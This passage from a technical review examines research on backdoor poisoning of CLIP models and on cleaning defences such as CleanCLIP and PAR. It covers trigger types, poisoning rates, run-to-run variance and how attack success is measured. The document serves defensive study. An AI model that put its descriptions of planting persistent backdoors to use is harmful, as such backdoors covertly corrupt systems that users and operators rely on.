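Verma and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether CleanCLIP's success depends on how the poisoned model was originally trained. Some developers add a self-supervised loss to CLIP's original training because it improves accuracy, so Verma and colleagues trained poisoned models with and without that loss and tried to clean both kinds with CleanCLIP.

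Most of their attacks used the familiar noise patch with "banana" as the target, at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. They trained ResNet-50 models on CC3M and on a larger set of 6 million pairs, and every model reached an ASR above 99%. Each cleaning run lasted 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, and they measured accuracy and ASR after every epoch. They counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or less, and reported the highest accuracy among the clean models.

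The table shows how much accuracy changed, relative to the poisoned model, in reaching that level.

| Poisoned model | Contrastive loss only | With self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | 3% gain | 17% loss |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | 1% gain | 45% loss |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | 17% loss | 33% loss |
| Vision transformer, 6 million pairs | 30% loss | 41% loss |
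| Label-consistent attack | 10% gain | 16% loss |

In every row, cleaning had a worse effect on accuracy when the original training included the self-supervised loss. Of the two ResNet-50 models trained on 6 million pairs, the one trained without this loss went from 23.76% to 24.04%, while the one trained with it fell from 23.86% to 13.05%. Neither the ASR nor the clean accuracy of the poisoned models predicted this difference.

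The left column is also relevant to the dispute about CleanCLIP, because it shows that the starting model affects how well CleanCLIP works even when the trigger does not change. With the same noise patch, the ResNet-50 models trained from scratch lost no accuracy, while OpenAI's model lost 17%.

One possible explanation is that CleanCLIP has little effect on a model already trained with the same two losses on poisoned data. To test this, Verma and colleagues added a third loss, which trains the image encoder to sort images into groups. It did not help, and they concluded that the original training had planted the backdoor more firmly. However, a different third loss might still work. Stronger regularisation, adding noise to the weights, twice as much clean data, 100 epochs of cleaning and a higher λ also failed to produce a model that was both clean and accurate, although some improved the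 trade-off.

The two kinds of model differed in batch size as well as in their original loss. Verma and colleagues used a batch size of 256 for the contrastive loss alone and 128 for both losses. Over 64 epochs on 6 million pairs, that makes 1.5 million updates with the contrastive loss alone and 3 million with both. The extra updates could themselves have made the backdoor harder to remove, and a comparison with equal batch sizes would show whether they did.

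Their selection method also gave CleanCLIP an advantage that real defenders lack. The 14 learning rates and 20 epochs give 280 versions of the cleaned model, and choosing the best one requires knowing the trigger. This mattered little for models trained with the contrastive loss alone, because the runs they plotted settled at a high accuracy and a low ASR. For the other models, the best version appeared partway through cleaning, and further cleaning could lower the accuracy and raise the ASR again, so a defender who could not measure the ASR would not know when to stop.

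### How much clean data, and from where?

Cleaning experiments also differ in the data they use. Bansal and colleagues cleaned a model backdoored with the noise patch using 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs from CC3M. The ASR was 53%, 50.3% and 10.5% respectively, so nearly all of the improvement came from the increase from 50,000 to 100,000 pairs. For blended noise and the warp, the ASR was already below 6% with 10,000 pairs. Clean accuracy stayed between 18% and 19% throughout.

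PAR's results show a different pattern:

| Clean pairs | Striped patch, accuracy | Striped patch, ASR | Blended stripes, accuracy | Blended stripes, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48.4% | 76.8% | 48.4% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 | 48.8% | 56.0% | 48.1% | 0.5% |
| 250,000 | 53.0% | 42.4% | 53.5% | 0.1% |

With less data, PAR removed less of the backdoor and reduced the model's accuracy more. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, describe the same problem for defences that fine-tune a whole model, especially when clean data are scarce. This problem may not have appeared in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because their model was trained only on CC3M, the source of the cleaning data. OpenAI's model was trained on 400 million pairs that were more varied, so fine-tuning could erase more of what it had learned. PAR also deliberately disrupts the embeddings and then needs data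 to repair them.

Neither experiment fully separates the amount of data from the amount of training. At a fixed number of epochs, fewer pairs also mean fewer updates. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to train on the smaller datasets for more epochs.

The source of the data matters as well, and which source is better depends on the trigger. Bansal and colleagues cleaned the same poisoned models with 100,000 pairs from either MSCOCO or SBU Captions:

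| Trigger | ASR after cleaning with MSCOCO | ASR after cleaning with SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 29.31% | 2.5% |
| Blended noise | 0% | 19.74% |
| Warp | 3.79% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent patch | 5.96% | 0.04% |

SBU Captions worked far better against both patch attacks, and MSCOCO worked far better against blended noise. Accuracy fell from roughly 19% before cleaning to about 15% in all eight cases. Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of dataset, but their unusually high learning rate in these runs could also have contributed.

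Singh and colleagues tried synthetic data with images generated by a text-to-image model. For the striped patch on ViT-B/32, PAR left an ASR of 50.1% with 250,000 pairs from CC3M but only 15.9% with the same number of synthetic pairs. Accuracy was also lower with the synthetic pairs, at 50.0% compared with 54.4%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, the ASR was 3.7% and the accuracy 48.0%. Synthetic data may be better at removing this backdoor, or it may just push the model further from its original state. Comparing the two data sources at the same accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

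All these methods assume that the cleaning data contain no poison, and even a few poisoned pairs can matter a lot. When Verma and colleagues left five among 100,000 pairs, CleanCLIP could preserve accuracy only by leaving an ASR of 30% to 50%, even for models trained with the contrastive loss alone. PAR did better in a similar test, though with a trigger that is easier for it to remove. With 50 poisoned images added to 250,000 clean ones, its ASR for blended stripes rose from 0.1% to 10.7%, and accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.8%. Nobody in these papers tested both methods on the same contaminated data, so the difference may come from the trigger.

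### Moving a defence from training to fine-tuning

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both protect a model during pre-training. SafeCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman presented in *Better Safe than Sorry*, sorts the training data into safe and risky pairs as training proceeds. Singh and colleagues had to adapt both methods to an already trained model to compare them with CleanCLIP and PAR.

The RoCLIP baseline appears to have started from OpenAI's clean model and trained on the poisoned data for 24 epochs with RoCLIP's method. This tests whether RoCLIP can stop a backdoor from forming. CleanCLIP and PAR instead start from a poisoned model and try to remove its backdoor, using clean data that RoCLIP does not get. The same table reports the results for all three methods, although they measure different things.

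RoCLIP still performed poorly after tuning. At a learning rate of 0.000005, it left an ASR of 82.0% for the striped patch and an accuracy of 48.2%. At 0.00002, the ASR fell to 45.0%, but the accuracy also fell, to 40.7%. Both accuracies are well below the 59.6% at which OpenAI's model starts. RoCLIP's swapped captions may do little harm to a model trained from scratch, but they could easily blur distinctions that a trained model has already learned. These results are therefore poor evidence of how RoCLIP performs in its intended setting.

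Adapting SafeCLIP was harder still. On a model with blended stripes, Singh and colleagues got an accuracy of 39% and an ASR of 41%, compared with 53.5% and 0.1% for PAR. They say they could not reach a reasonable accuracy and left SafeCLIP out of the main comparison. That seems right, because a failed adaptation is better evidence about the adaptation than about the method.

Singh and colleagues also did the reverse and tested PAR in SafeCLIP's setting. Using poisoned images from the SafeCLIP group, they trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs with blended noise as the trigger. PAR reduced the ASR from 91.3% to 0%, while accuracy went from 5.9% to 6.1%. This shows that PAR can clean a model poisoned from scratch. But blended noise was also the trigger that PAR removed completely in other experiments, and the model's accuracy was too low to show much about whether PAR preserves it.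 Singh and colleagues report no SafeCLIP result on the same data for comparison.

### Did PAR get a fair comparison?

Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and PAR on the striped patch, a trigger they had themselves proposed to show that CleanCLIP could fail. Their choice of trigger therefore needs the same scrutiny as Liang and colleagues' tuning.

There are good arguments for tuning on a single trigger. A defender does not know the attacker's trigger, so tuning a method separately for each attack would be unrealistic. All three methods were also tuned on the same trigger. Singh and colleagues chose PAR's threshold to roughly match CleanCLIP's accuracy rather than to minimise ASR. On ResNet-50, the two accuracies stayed close for the other triggers, usually differing by less than half a point.

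Tuning on a hard trigger may produce settings that are unsuitable for easier ones. CleanCLIP needed a fairly high learning rate to have any effect against stripes, and that rate then reduced accuracy on every other model. Tuning on a noise patch might have led to a lower rate. A fairer test would tune all methods on several triggers, including some from earlier papers, and test them on others. The result for the striped patch on ResNet-50 also comes from the case used for tuning, so the results for other triggers are better evidence.

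PAR also had a learning-rate schedule of its own, which starts at 0.00003 and drops quickly. To separate the schedule from the loss, Singh and colleagues ran PAR again with CleanCLIP's schedule:

| Trigger | CleanCLIP | PAR, CleanCLIP's schedule | PAR, own schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 62.3% (accuracy 53.0%) | 51.5% (53.1%) | 42.4% (53.0%) |
| Blended stripes | 61.8% (53.1%) | 25.4% (55.1%) | 0.1% (53.5%) |

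The PAR paper states that the schedule has little effect, but its results show a larger one. For the striped patch, changing the schedule cut PAR's lead over CleanCLIP from 20 points to 11, a small lead given how much PAR's results vary between runs. For blended stripes, PAR's ASR rose from 0.1% to 25.4%, though its accuracy was also 1.6 points higher. PAR still did better than CleanCLIP on both triggers, so its loss seems to help, but the schedule accounts for a good part of the advantage. The paper did not test CleanCLIP with PAR's schedule.

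PAR also ran for twice as many epochs as CleanCLIP, ten instead of five. A step takes the same amount of compute in both methods, 1.5 times as much as an ordinary CLIP step. Their batch sizes may also have differed. The paper lists 512×4 for PAR, and a plot showing about 1,200 steps is consistent with 2,048 pairs per batch. For CleanCLIP, the paper lists 256 without stating whether this is the total or the number per processor.

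### Why a curve is fairer than a point

A low ASR is easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter, because a badly damaged model rarely gives either the right answer or the attacker's. *InverTune* (2025) gives an extreme example, using a defence with a setting that balances removing the backdoor against keeping the model useful. With this set to zero, the ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing on ImageNet.

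Less extreme choices of learning rate can also decide which method seems better. On the striped patch, PAR had an ASR of 42.4%, which is 47 points better than CleanCLIP at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 26 points worse than CleanCLIP at 0.00003. Both comparisons are misleading because the methods' accuracies differ by about three points in each. At 0.00002, where both methods have an accuracy of 53.0%, PAR's ASR is 20 points better.

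Plotting the attack success rate (ASR) against clean accuracy for many settings of each defence makes it possible to compare defences without picking one setting for each. A defence with a lower ASR at every accuracy is better, however much accuracy a defender is willing to lose. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on that amount. Defenders can choose a setting by its clean accuracy but not by its ASR, because they need to know the trigger to measure the ASR.

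Such a comparison is needed for the largest ASR gap between CleanCLIP and PAR, 84.5 points on ViT-L/14 with the striped patch. Accuracy there was 68.7% for CleanCLIP and 65.8% for PAR. On ResNet-50, giving up about three points of accuracy had lowered CleanCLIP's ASR by 45 points. PAR may well be better on ViT-L/14 too, but one result for each method isn't enough to tell by how much.

A curve can still mislead if it covers only some of the settings. Singh and colleagues plot a curve for each method on the striped patch, varying PAR's threshold and CleanCLIP's λ. PAR's curve reaches an ASR near zero, while CleanCLIP's stays high. But their earlier sweep showed that CleanCLIP also responds to the learning rate, reaching an ASR of 16.8% at an accuracy of 49.8%. A comparison of the methods should include that result, even if the self-supervised loss did not produce it.

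Changing PAR's threshold does not always weaken the attack much. On ViT-B/32, raising it from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered the ASR for the striped patch only from 50.1% to 40.6% and reduced accuracy by about two points. SigLIP's loss has a different scale, so Singh and colleagues had to pick a new threshold for it, and they chose 3.4 without a search.

The plots by Verma and colleagues come closer to a full curve because they include every epoch at every learning rate. Papers with less space could report the ASR at two or three fixed drops in accuracy, such as one, three and five points, along with the settings they searched for each method.

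## Repeated training runs and random variation

Two training runs with identical settings rarely give exactly the same attack success rate, so part of any difference between two published rates is due to chance. The size of that part depends on which images the researchers tested and on random variation in training.

### Test images and training runs

An ASR measured on a sample of images is an estimate of the rate on all images of that kind. If a backdoor works on a share p of them and the test uses n images, the measured share typically misses p by about one standard error:

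$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Singh and colleagues test on ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images. For the 42.4% that PAR left with the striped patch, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.424\times 0.576}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.0022$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues measured ASR on only 300 images, which gives an error of about 2.4 points for their undefended model's 78%.

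The other source of uncertainty is the training itself. Random numbers set the initial weights of a new model, the order of the training pairs, the position of a randomly placed patch and any distortions of the images. A seed is the number from which a program generates these random choices, so changing the seed gives a different run of the same experiment. Testing on more images does not reduce this variation, because it only measures the same trained model more precisely. To estimate the variation, researchers have to train again with other seeds. They usually report the mean and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single run typically is from the mean.

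A cleaned model has been through two such processes, poisoning and cleaning, and both can vary.

### Thirty-two models for each setting

Carlini and Terzis dealt with this problem more carefully than most. In their attacks on a single image, each model can only succeed or fail, so they trained 32 models and counted the successes. Even with 32 attempts per dataset, the gap between their 40% success rate on CC3M and 20% on YFCC is only about 1.8 standard errors, so some or all of it could be chance.

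One model can be poisoned with several attacks on different images, so 32 models covered all the poison counts in that experiment. Each backdoor needs a separate model, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, 96 in total. At about 100 GPU-hours per model, this took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. The paper gives the calculation as 3 × 32 × 12, which is only 1,152. The 12 is probably the number of hours each model took on their eight GPUs, since multiplying 1,152 by eight gives 9,216.

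Carlini and Terzis's average success rate of 50% is fairly reliable because it comes from 32 models. Success rates with that average can't have a standard deviation much above 50 points, so the standard error of the mean is at most about nine points. Bansal and colleagues reported 98.1% for the same poison count, which is far outside that margin, but their figure comes from one model. A single run at 98.1% would be unremarkable if half of Carlini and Terzis's models had success rates near 100% and half near zero.

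Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because Bansal and colleagues' model with 75 poisoned pairs and Huang and colleagues' model also had a high ASR. If each attack had an even chance of success, all three would succeed one time in eight, and the chance with 75 pairs should be lower than even. The later results suggest that duplicating Carlini and Terzis's work was worthwhile, although they wrote that they had evaluated the attack so thoroughly that others would not need to.

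### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for the rest of the study, so Carlini and Terzis switched to the backdoor z-score, which measures how much more alike images become when they carry the trigger. If f(u) is the embedding of image u, and u ⊕ b is the same image with the trigger added, the printed definition is:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{Mean}_{u,v}\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle-\operatorname{Mean}_{u,v}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{Var}_{u,v}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

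The denominator is given as the variance, but a z-score normally divides by its square root, the standard deviation. The paper's numbers show that it used the standard deviation. It describes the gap between the average similarities of triggered and ordinary pairs, 0.78 and about 0.1, as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would have given a score of about 37, while the scores the paper discusses are all below 6.

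The z-score should be steadier than the ASR. An image counts towards the ASR only if the target's caption ranks above 999 others, so a slight shift in the embeddings can change the outcome for many images. The z-score relies on an average similarity, which the same shift changes only slightly. Carlini and Terzis therefore considered eight models per setting enough when using the z-score, which reduced the compute for their poison-count sweep from about 32,000 GPU-hours to 8,000.

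The drawback is that the formula contains no captions, so it measures whether triggered images end up close together but not whether they end up close to the target. Carlini and Terzis justify the measure by showing that the more similar two images are, the more likely the model is to give them the same label, but that label need not be the attacker's.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a model with the averages above could score at most about 6.6. Scores close to that limit have little room to vary.

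### When the same recipe both works and fails

The clearest example of random variation comes from an experiment on model size. Two models with 5 million parameters, trained with the same recipe, had z-scores of 5.4 and 0.3. Models with 30 million parameters all had z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9.

A group that trained one small model and got 0.3 would conclude that such models are too small to backdoor, while another group could get 5.4 and conclude that they are as vulnerable as large ones. A mean and standard deviation would also describe these results poorly. If half the models scored 0.3 and half scored 5.4, the mean would be about 2.9, which is not close to any model's score. In such cases, publishing every individual result is better.

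Results seem to vary most between runs when an attack is on the edge between working and failing. There is less room for variation when a backdoor nearly always works or when cleaning has almost removed it.

### What later papers repeat

Singh and colleagues ran PAR three times on each of three ResNet-50 attacks:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet | ASR, COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
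| Striped patch | 53.0% ± 0.6 | 42.4% ± 6.1 | 20.9% ± 3.2 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 53.4% ± 0.4 | 30.4% ± 3.1 | 31.2% ± 2.4 |
| Blended stripes | 53.5% ± 0.2 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 5.0% ± 0.4 |

The paper describes the variation between runs as marginal. That is fair for clean accuracy and for blended stripes, but the striped patch's standard deviation of 6.1 points is larger than some of the gaps the paper reports between defences. That figure is also only a rough estimate, because it comes from three runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 points.

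These runs probably repeat only the cleaning. Singh and colleagues say they checked the variation because PAR applies its two augmentations at random, and for Liang-BadCLIP they had only one poisoned model, the released one. Poisoning the model again could add to the spread. The only hint of how much comes from blended noise on ViT-B/32, where the ASR before cleaning is 50.9% in one of their tables and 51.5% in another, perhaps because they poisoned the model twice. They report no spread for CleanCLIP.

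Three papers from 2026 compare many attacks or defences, and only one of them clearly repeats its training runs. That paper, *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026), audits how backdoored CLIP models behave in different uses, and it trains with three seeds for some of its main results. On CIFAR-10, the five repeated attacks all had average success rates above 99%, and the largest standard deviation was 0.12 points. The attacks work reliably in that setting, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for variation. The repeats do not include ToxicTextCLIP, the text attack by Yao and colleagues, which had a much lower score on its own retrieval test. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when Xiang and colleagues picked the best of eight settings. Picking the best of several single runs favours lucky ones, so repeats would have been more useful for this attack.

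The repeated runs also don't seem to include all of the models that Xiang and colleagues audited. They list a clean accuracy of 97.06% for their audited Liang-BadCLIP model, but a mean of 97.81% ± 0.02 across three seeds. None of three results can be more than about 1.2 standard deviations from their mean, and 97.06% is more than 30 away. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the audited model must come from a different run, probably with different settings.

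The other two papers mostly give one number per experiment. *BadCLIP++* compares 13 attacks using single values for attack success rate. Its detection rates come in steps of 10%, which could mean ten models or trials for each attack. Chen and colleagues also use single values to compare defences against nine attacks, and they mention no seeds or repeated runs in their description of the setup.

Chen and colleagues seem to have repeated some runs without presenting them as repeats. One table gives CASCADE's clean accuracy against each attack, and another compares captioning models within CASCADE, including the default one. For the four attacks that appear in both, the default version's clean accuracy differs between the tables by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If the settings were the same, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.4 points, similar to PAR's.

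Some results may also be shared between papers. Chen and colleagues and *BadCLIP++* report the same clean accuracy and ASR after the CleanCLIP defence for the noise patch, blended noise and Liang-BadCLIP attacks. All six numbers match to two decimal places, although the stated poisoning rates differ (0.5% and 0.3%). Chen and colleagues write that they re-implemented the defences, but the numbers probably have a common source, so they count as one measurement.

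### Can a gap of 3.3 points rank two defences?

With "refrigerator" as the target, Singh and colleagues report an ASR of 37.7% after CleanCLIP and 34.4% after PAR. The standard error from sampling test images is about 0.2 points for each figure and about 0.3 for their difference. The gap of 3.3 points is therefore more than ten standard errors, but this calculation doesn't include variation between training runs.

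The variation between runs changes this completely. Nobody repeated the refrigerator experiment, so the best available estimate is the 6.1 points from PAR's runs with "banana". If CleanCLIP varies equally, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{6.1^2+6.1^2}\approx 8.6$$

percentage points. Two equally good defences would then differ by 3.3 points or more in about 70% of such comparisons. Even if PAR really were 3.3 points better on average, CleanCLIP would come out ahead about a third of the time. These two results therefore can't rank the defences. It would take about 27 runs of each method before a gap of 3.3 points amounted to two standard errors.

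PAR's 20-point lead on the striped patch with "banana" is stronger evidence, but not conclusive by itself. The lead is the difference between the mean of three PAR runs and what appears to be one CleanCLIP run. Under the same assumptions, and allowing for how poorly three runs estimate the spread, equally good methods would show a gap this large about one time in ten.

The better argument for PAR is its consistency. In the main ImageNet comparisons on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, PAR had the lower ASR in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of PAR winning all 14 untied comparisons would be about 1 in 16,000. Testing many triggers once each can therefore show which method tends to be better, though the size of any single gap remains uncertain.

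### Cheaper repeats, but always from the same model

The computing required is a good reason not to repeat from-scratch poisoning, but a weaker reason not to repeat fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues poison public models specifically to save computing. Their recipe processes 400,000 pairs five times, or 2 million in total, compared with 90 million for each model that Carlini and Terzis trained. At that ratio, 100 GPU-hours of training from scratch would fall to about two on the same hardware, so poisoning 32 public models would take less computing than training one model from scratch.

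Cleaning also takes little compute. By the same estimate, a CleanCLIP run takes about two GPU-hours and a PAR run about four, because PAR trains for twice as many epochs. The refrigerator comparison needs 27 runs of each method, which would take about 170 GPU-hours in total, less than training two models from scratch.

Starting from pretrained weights is less realistic than training from scratch, since poisoned web data would usually reach a model during its original training. The repeated runs by Singh and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues all start from OpenAI's weights, so they leave out variation from the original training. They can't show how often a backdoor attack would succeed on a model trained from scratch. Carlini and Terzis saw the same recipe both succeed and fail in that setting.

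A study of defences could combine the two approaches by poisoning a few models from scratch and cleaning each of them many times. Differences between cleaning runs on the same model would show how much the defence's results vary, and differences between models would show how much those results depend on the original training.

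## One poisoned model measured in several ways

The attack success rate (ASR) of a single trained model depends on how it is tested. Singh and colleagues poisoned a ViT-B/32 model with blended triangles, cleaned it with PAR and tested the same cleaned weights on two tasks. The ASR was 15.9% for classifying triggered ImageNet photos and 91.5% for retrieving captions for triggered COCO photos.

### Which images and how many classes

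Not every paper leaves the target class out of the ASR. Bansal and colleagues do, while Singh and colleagues describe the ASR as the percentage of triggered images that the model labels "banana". Suppose that target images make up a share q of the test set, that a share r of them keep the target label, and that the ASR on all other images is p. The ASR on the full test set is then:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}=(1-q)\,p+q\,r$$

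The share q is 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10. If a defence leaves p at 5% and the model recognises every target image, the ASR on all images is 5.1% on ImageNet and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. With the target images included, even an accurate model without a backdoor would exceed Verma and colleagues' 5% limit for a clean model on CIFAR-10.

Published figures for clean models show this floor. Bansal and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% for OpenAI's clean model on ImageNet, while Xiang and colleagues report about 9.9% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues may use both definitions, because they also report 0.17% for an image encoder that training had left unchanged, which makes sense only if they left out the target images.

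The number of classes also affects how hard the attack is. The target's caption must score higher than 999 others on ImageNet but only nine on CIFAR-10. A backdoor that moves image embeddings only roughly towards the target could succeed often on CIFAR-10 but rarely on ImageNet, so an ASR near 100% on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of a strong backdoor than the same figure on ImageNet.

### One label or five captions

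The ImageNet test counts only the model's first choice, while Singh and colleagues' COCO test accepts the target anywhere in the top five captions. That might suggest that the COCO figure is always higher, but it isn't:

| Encoder and trigger | Defence | ImageNet, first choice | COCO, top five captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, triangles | CleanCLIP | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| ViT-B/32, triangles | PAR | 15.9% | 91.5% |
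| ResNet-50, triangles | RoCLIP | 37.1% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50, triangles | CleanCLIP | 48.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50, striped patch | CleanCLIP | 62.3% | 52.1% |
| ResNet-50, striped patch | PAR | 42.4% | 20.9% |

The choice of test can change both the ranking of two defences and the gap between them. Against triangle triggers on ResNet-50, RoCLIP has a lower ASR than CleanCLIP on ImageNet but a higher one on COCO. On ViT-B/32, PAR's ASR is 75.5 percentage points lower than CleanCLIP's on ImageNet but only seven points lower on COCO.

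PAR may have produced the ViT-B/32 result by pushing "banana" out of first place but not far down the list. The results can't confirm this because the two tests also use different photos and different competing texts. Reporting both first-choice and top-five results on each dataset would separate these effects.

COCO may also have a minimum ASR above zero. After successful cleaning, the ASR on ImageNet often reaches 0.0%, but the lowest values on COCO are around 1.4%. Some COCO photos probably show real bananas, so a caption about bananas is correct for them. Publishing the clean model's score on the same test would show how much of the remaining ASR is due to the backdoor.

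### The wording of the class captions

Zero-shot classification also depends on the captions that describe the classes. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the same backdoored models with three kinds of caption. The first was the usual template with the class name. The second used several detailed GPT-4 descriptions of each class, with their embeddings averaged. The third added an unrelated sentence to the template, such as one about sunlight on a busy street.

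The poisoned model is OpenAI's ResNet-50, fine-tuned on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of which were poisoned. The results below are for the target class "ant".

| Class captions | Clean accuracy, patch model | ASR, patch | ASR, label-consistent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 53.9% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Detailed descriptions | 48.3% | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Template and unrelated sentence | 29.0% | 84.0% | 11.6% |

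Changing only the captions to unrelated sentences cut the ASR of the label-consistent attack from 97.1% to 11.6%. These captions also greatly reduced accuracy, so they are not much of a defence. Their effect also varies between targets, and with "basketball" as the target, the same type of caption left the label-consistent patch with an ASR of 80.6%.

The template probably gives the highest ASR for the patch because Niu and colleagues also used it for the poisoned captions. The same overlap may explain the high ASRs with 300 poisoned pairs. Singh and colleagues also take their poisoned captions from a set of zero-shot templates. Papers should therefore report the captions used for poisoning and for testing, and ideally include a test where the two differ.

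### Linear probes

Users who keep only CLIP's image encoder often freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings. Like zero-shot classification, a probe compares the image embedding with one vector per class, but it learns these vectors from labelled images instead of taking them from captions.

This difference matters for a backdoor because poisoning ties the trigger to captions about bananas, while the probe learns "banana" from clean photos. Bansal and colleagues found that a poisoned model embedded triggered images far from real photos of the target. The distance they report corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.25, which rose to about 0.75 after cleaning. So a model can match triggered images with the word "banana" without embedding them near photos of bananas.

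Published results on probes are inconsistent. Carlini and Terzis trained their probe on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. In their attacks on a single image, the probe was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was. But with backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable even when the probe was not. They had no explanation for this and left it to future work.

Bansal and colleagues also trained a probe on ImageNet, using a model they had poisoned from scratch with 1,500 noise patches. The probe's ASR was 89.81%, compared with 99.94% in zero-shot classification. CleanCLIP lowered these to 3.73% and 10.46%. The backdoor clearly carried over to the probe, though it was weaker there in both cases. By contrast, *BadCLIP++* reports an ASR of 0.19% for a noise patch in a similar test on a model poisoned by fine-tuning.

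These findings don't necessarily conflict. Carlini and Terzis reported only that a backdoor can fail to affect a probe, and at 300 poisoned pairs their attack succeeded only about half the time even in zero-shot use. A backdoor may affect a probe only if it is stronger or comes from a different kind of training. Training probes on models with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs would test whether strength matters. The encoders already exist in such a sweep, and the probes need little computing.

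The result also depends on whether the user freezes the encoder. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the whole image encoder on labelled images removed the same backdoor completely, and clean accuracy was about 40% with either method. An ASR reported "after downstream training" could therefore be nearly 90% or nearly zero, depending on which weights the user updates.

### The DIFE audit

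The most systematic study of such differences is DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), an audit by Xiang and colleagues. They reproduced five attacks on the same starting model, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 with OpenAI's weights. They then froze each poisoned checkpoint and changed only how a later system used it, so differences between the tests could not come from further training.

The attacks are Liang-BadCLIP, Bai-BadCLIP, BadEncoder, ToxicTextCLIP and Carlini and Terzis's attack, which the audit calls contrastive poisoning. The main tests use CIFAR-10 with "airplane" as the target.

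Before measuring anything, Xiang and colleagues specify five things for each combination of checkpoint and use. In text reranking, for example, a system sorts a fixed list of images by how well they match a query:

- **Component read:** the part of CLIP's output that the system uses. This can be the image embedding, the text embedding or, as in reranking, the score that compares them.
- **Trigger channel:** the way the trigger gets in. Here it is part of the query text.
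- **Target event:** what counts as success for the attacker. Here an airplane has to reach the top of the list.
- **Reference condition:** what the result is compared with. Here it is the same list sorted with the same query but no trigger.
- **Metric:** the number reported. Here it is the share of queries with an airplane in first place, minus that share under the reference condition.

Xiang and colleagues mark a combination as not applicable if the trigger can't enter the system or the system can't produce the target event. For instance, a patch on an image can't enter a search system through the words of a query. Such combinations weren't tested because a test would make no sense. Scoring them zero would wrongly imply that the attack had a chance to work and failed.

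Counting entries marked not applicable as zeros would make attacks look less dangerous. BadEncoder has three scores in the audit, 0.9998, 0.9996 and 0.0001, and three entries marked not applicable. Its scores average 0.67, but the average would fall to 0.33 with the zeros included. Neither average is very useful, but the second would also depend on how many inapplicable tests were included.

The table gives the main results on a scale where 1 means the attack always succeeds. The reranking score is a difference, so it can be negative.

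| Attack | Zero-shot image classification | Image-text retrieval | Text reranking | Classifier on image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | Not applicable | 0.9996 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.0001 | Not applicable | 0.9992 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | Not applicable | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | 0.0009 | −0.025 | Not applicable |
| Bai-BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 0.0010 | Not applicable | 1.0000 |

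The first three attacks almost always succeed in image classification and almost never in image-text retrieval. Xiang and colleagues conclude that an attack's success on the test it was designed for can't establish how risky a checkpoint is in other uses. The last two attacks score near 0.097 on a test where a clean model also scores about 0.1, so their scores are not evidence of a weak backdoor.

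Bai-BadCLIP works only when its learned prompt and trigger are both present. Xiang and colleagues tested this by replacing one or both with clean versions. The score was 1.0000 with both present, 0.1002 with only the prompt, 0.0998 with only the trigger, and 0.1019 with neither.

That makes the attack's score of 1.0000 in the last column puzzling. A classifier that uses only image embeddings doesn't use the learned prompt, and this attack leaves CLIP's image encoder clean. The audit also reports 1.0000 for the attack's original test, which it calls "downstream classification" and which includes the prompt. The table probably repeats that result under a similar name. If so, the score is not evidence that the backdoor affects systems that reuse only the image embeddings.

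### Which encoder carries the backdoor?

To find out where a backdoor sits, Xiang and colleagues combined the image encoder of one model with the text encoder of another. For each attack they tested all four combinations of clean and poisoned encoders:

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
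| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

They then calculated how much of the full effect each poisoned encoder produces by itself. For the image encoder in Liang-BadCLIP, the share is:

$$\frac{0.9993-0.0992}{0.9994-0.0992}\approx 0.9999$$

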